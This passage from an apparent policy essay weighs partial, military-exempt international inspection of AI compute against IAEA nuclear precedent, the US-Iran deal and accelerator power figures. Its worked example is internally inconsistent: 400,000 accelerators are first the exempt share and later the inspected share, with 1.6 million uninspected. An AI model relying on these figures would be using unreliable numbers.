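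Partial oversight may also be all that great powers will accept, and the nuclear evidence for this is strong. None of the five nuclear-weapon states has opened its whole weapons programme to international inspectors, and the one draft agreement that would have stopped them from taking back surplus material never took effect. If negotiators insisted that an AI treaty cover every military data centre, the great powers might not accept any oversight at all.

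Advocates also hope that inspectors would learn on the job. The IAEA's experience partly supports them, since its unannounced visits to the American centrifuge plant at Portsmouth became a standard method elsewhere. An experienced inspectorate can also be useful in a crisis it failed to prevent. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, observed that bombs were falling on Iran although hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings. But when the United States and Iran later reached a deal, they assigned the IAEA to supervise the nuclear part. According to Sevinc (2026), in *IAEA chief says US-Iran deal grants agency access to Iranian nuclear sites*, the inspectors' first task was to get access to the nuclear material, including more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium, and confirm that none was missing.

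The hope that coverage would grow has weaker support. Belfield points out that the IAEA's first safeguards applied only to research reactors and small power reactors, and became extensive and intrusive over time. According to Von Knebel, the agency covered reactors of every size from the mid-1960s, then fuel factories and reprocessing plants, and later all the peaceful material in a country. But this growth happened mainly in countries without nuclear weapons. In the United States, the IAEA inspected reactors and fuel factories in the 1980s, but only a single vault in 2020. Great powers might open more AI sites after a frightening accident, but nothing in the voluntary offers would make them do so.

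Even partial oversight could reveal how much is exempt. If chip makers' records show that a country bought 2 million accelerators and it declares only 1.6 million, about 400,000 are outside oversight. Other governments could then judge what the exempt sites might be used for without entering them. A military might object, as France would over its weapons uranium, because these figures would reveal the size of the secret programme.

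### The case against it

Critics can reply that dangerous work would move to the exempt sites. Nuclear history is a poor test of this, because the nuclear-weapon states already had weapons plants when inspections began and did not need to move the work. Tritium production moved in the opposite direction, from military sites into civilian power stations.

The danger of a military exemption for AI depends on what has to be moved to a defence site. Copying a finished model there takes almost no effort, and neither does removing its safety features once it arrives. Moving a very large training run is much harder, because the site needs hundreds of thousands of accelerators and the electricity to run them. At Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 1 kilowatt each, the 400,000 accelerators in the example would use 400 megawatts. Other countries would notice a site that size, but they would have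 no right to enter it. An exemption that capped the number of military accelerators would therefore be much safer than one that did not, although inspectors would need the chip makers' records to check the cap.

The speed at which AI systems can change makes the problem worse. The nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a weapon, so that other governments would have time to react. Brundage thinks the equivalent period in AI could be hours or even seconds for some important changes, though the most dangerous ones might take months. If an army can adapt a model in an afternoon, advance notice of a withdrawal gives other governments very little time to respond.

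*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that enforcement is difficult when relations between countries are bad, even with inspection bodies as established as the IAEA. This problem affects complete oversight too, but it is worse under partial oversight, because a government that sees a suspicious exempt site cannot point to a breach of the rules.

Partial inspections could also make people feel safer than they should. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has already overstated to the American public what IAEA inspections prove. The IAEA's wording is more careful, but few people will read the clause about permitted withdrawals.

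The false reassurance would do more harm in AI if a rival slowed down because of it. Suppose inspectors found no forbidden training on the 400,000 accelerators they visited, and another country postponed its own large run as a result. That country would have relied on a finding that did not cover the other 1.6 million. The agency could reduce this risk by stating in every report how many accelerators it had inspected, how many the inspected country was known to own, and how long the uninspected ones would need for a run above the limit.
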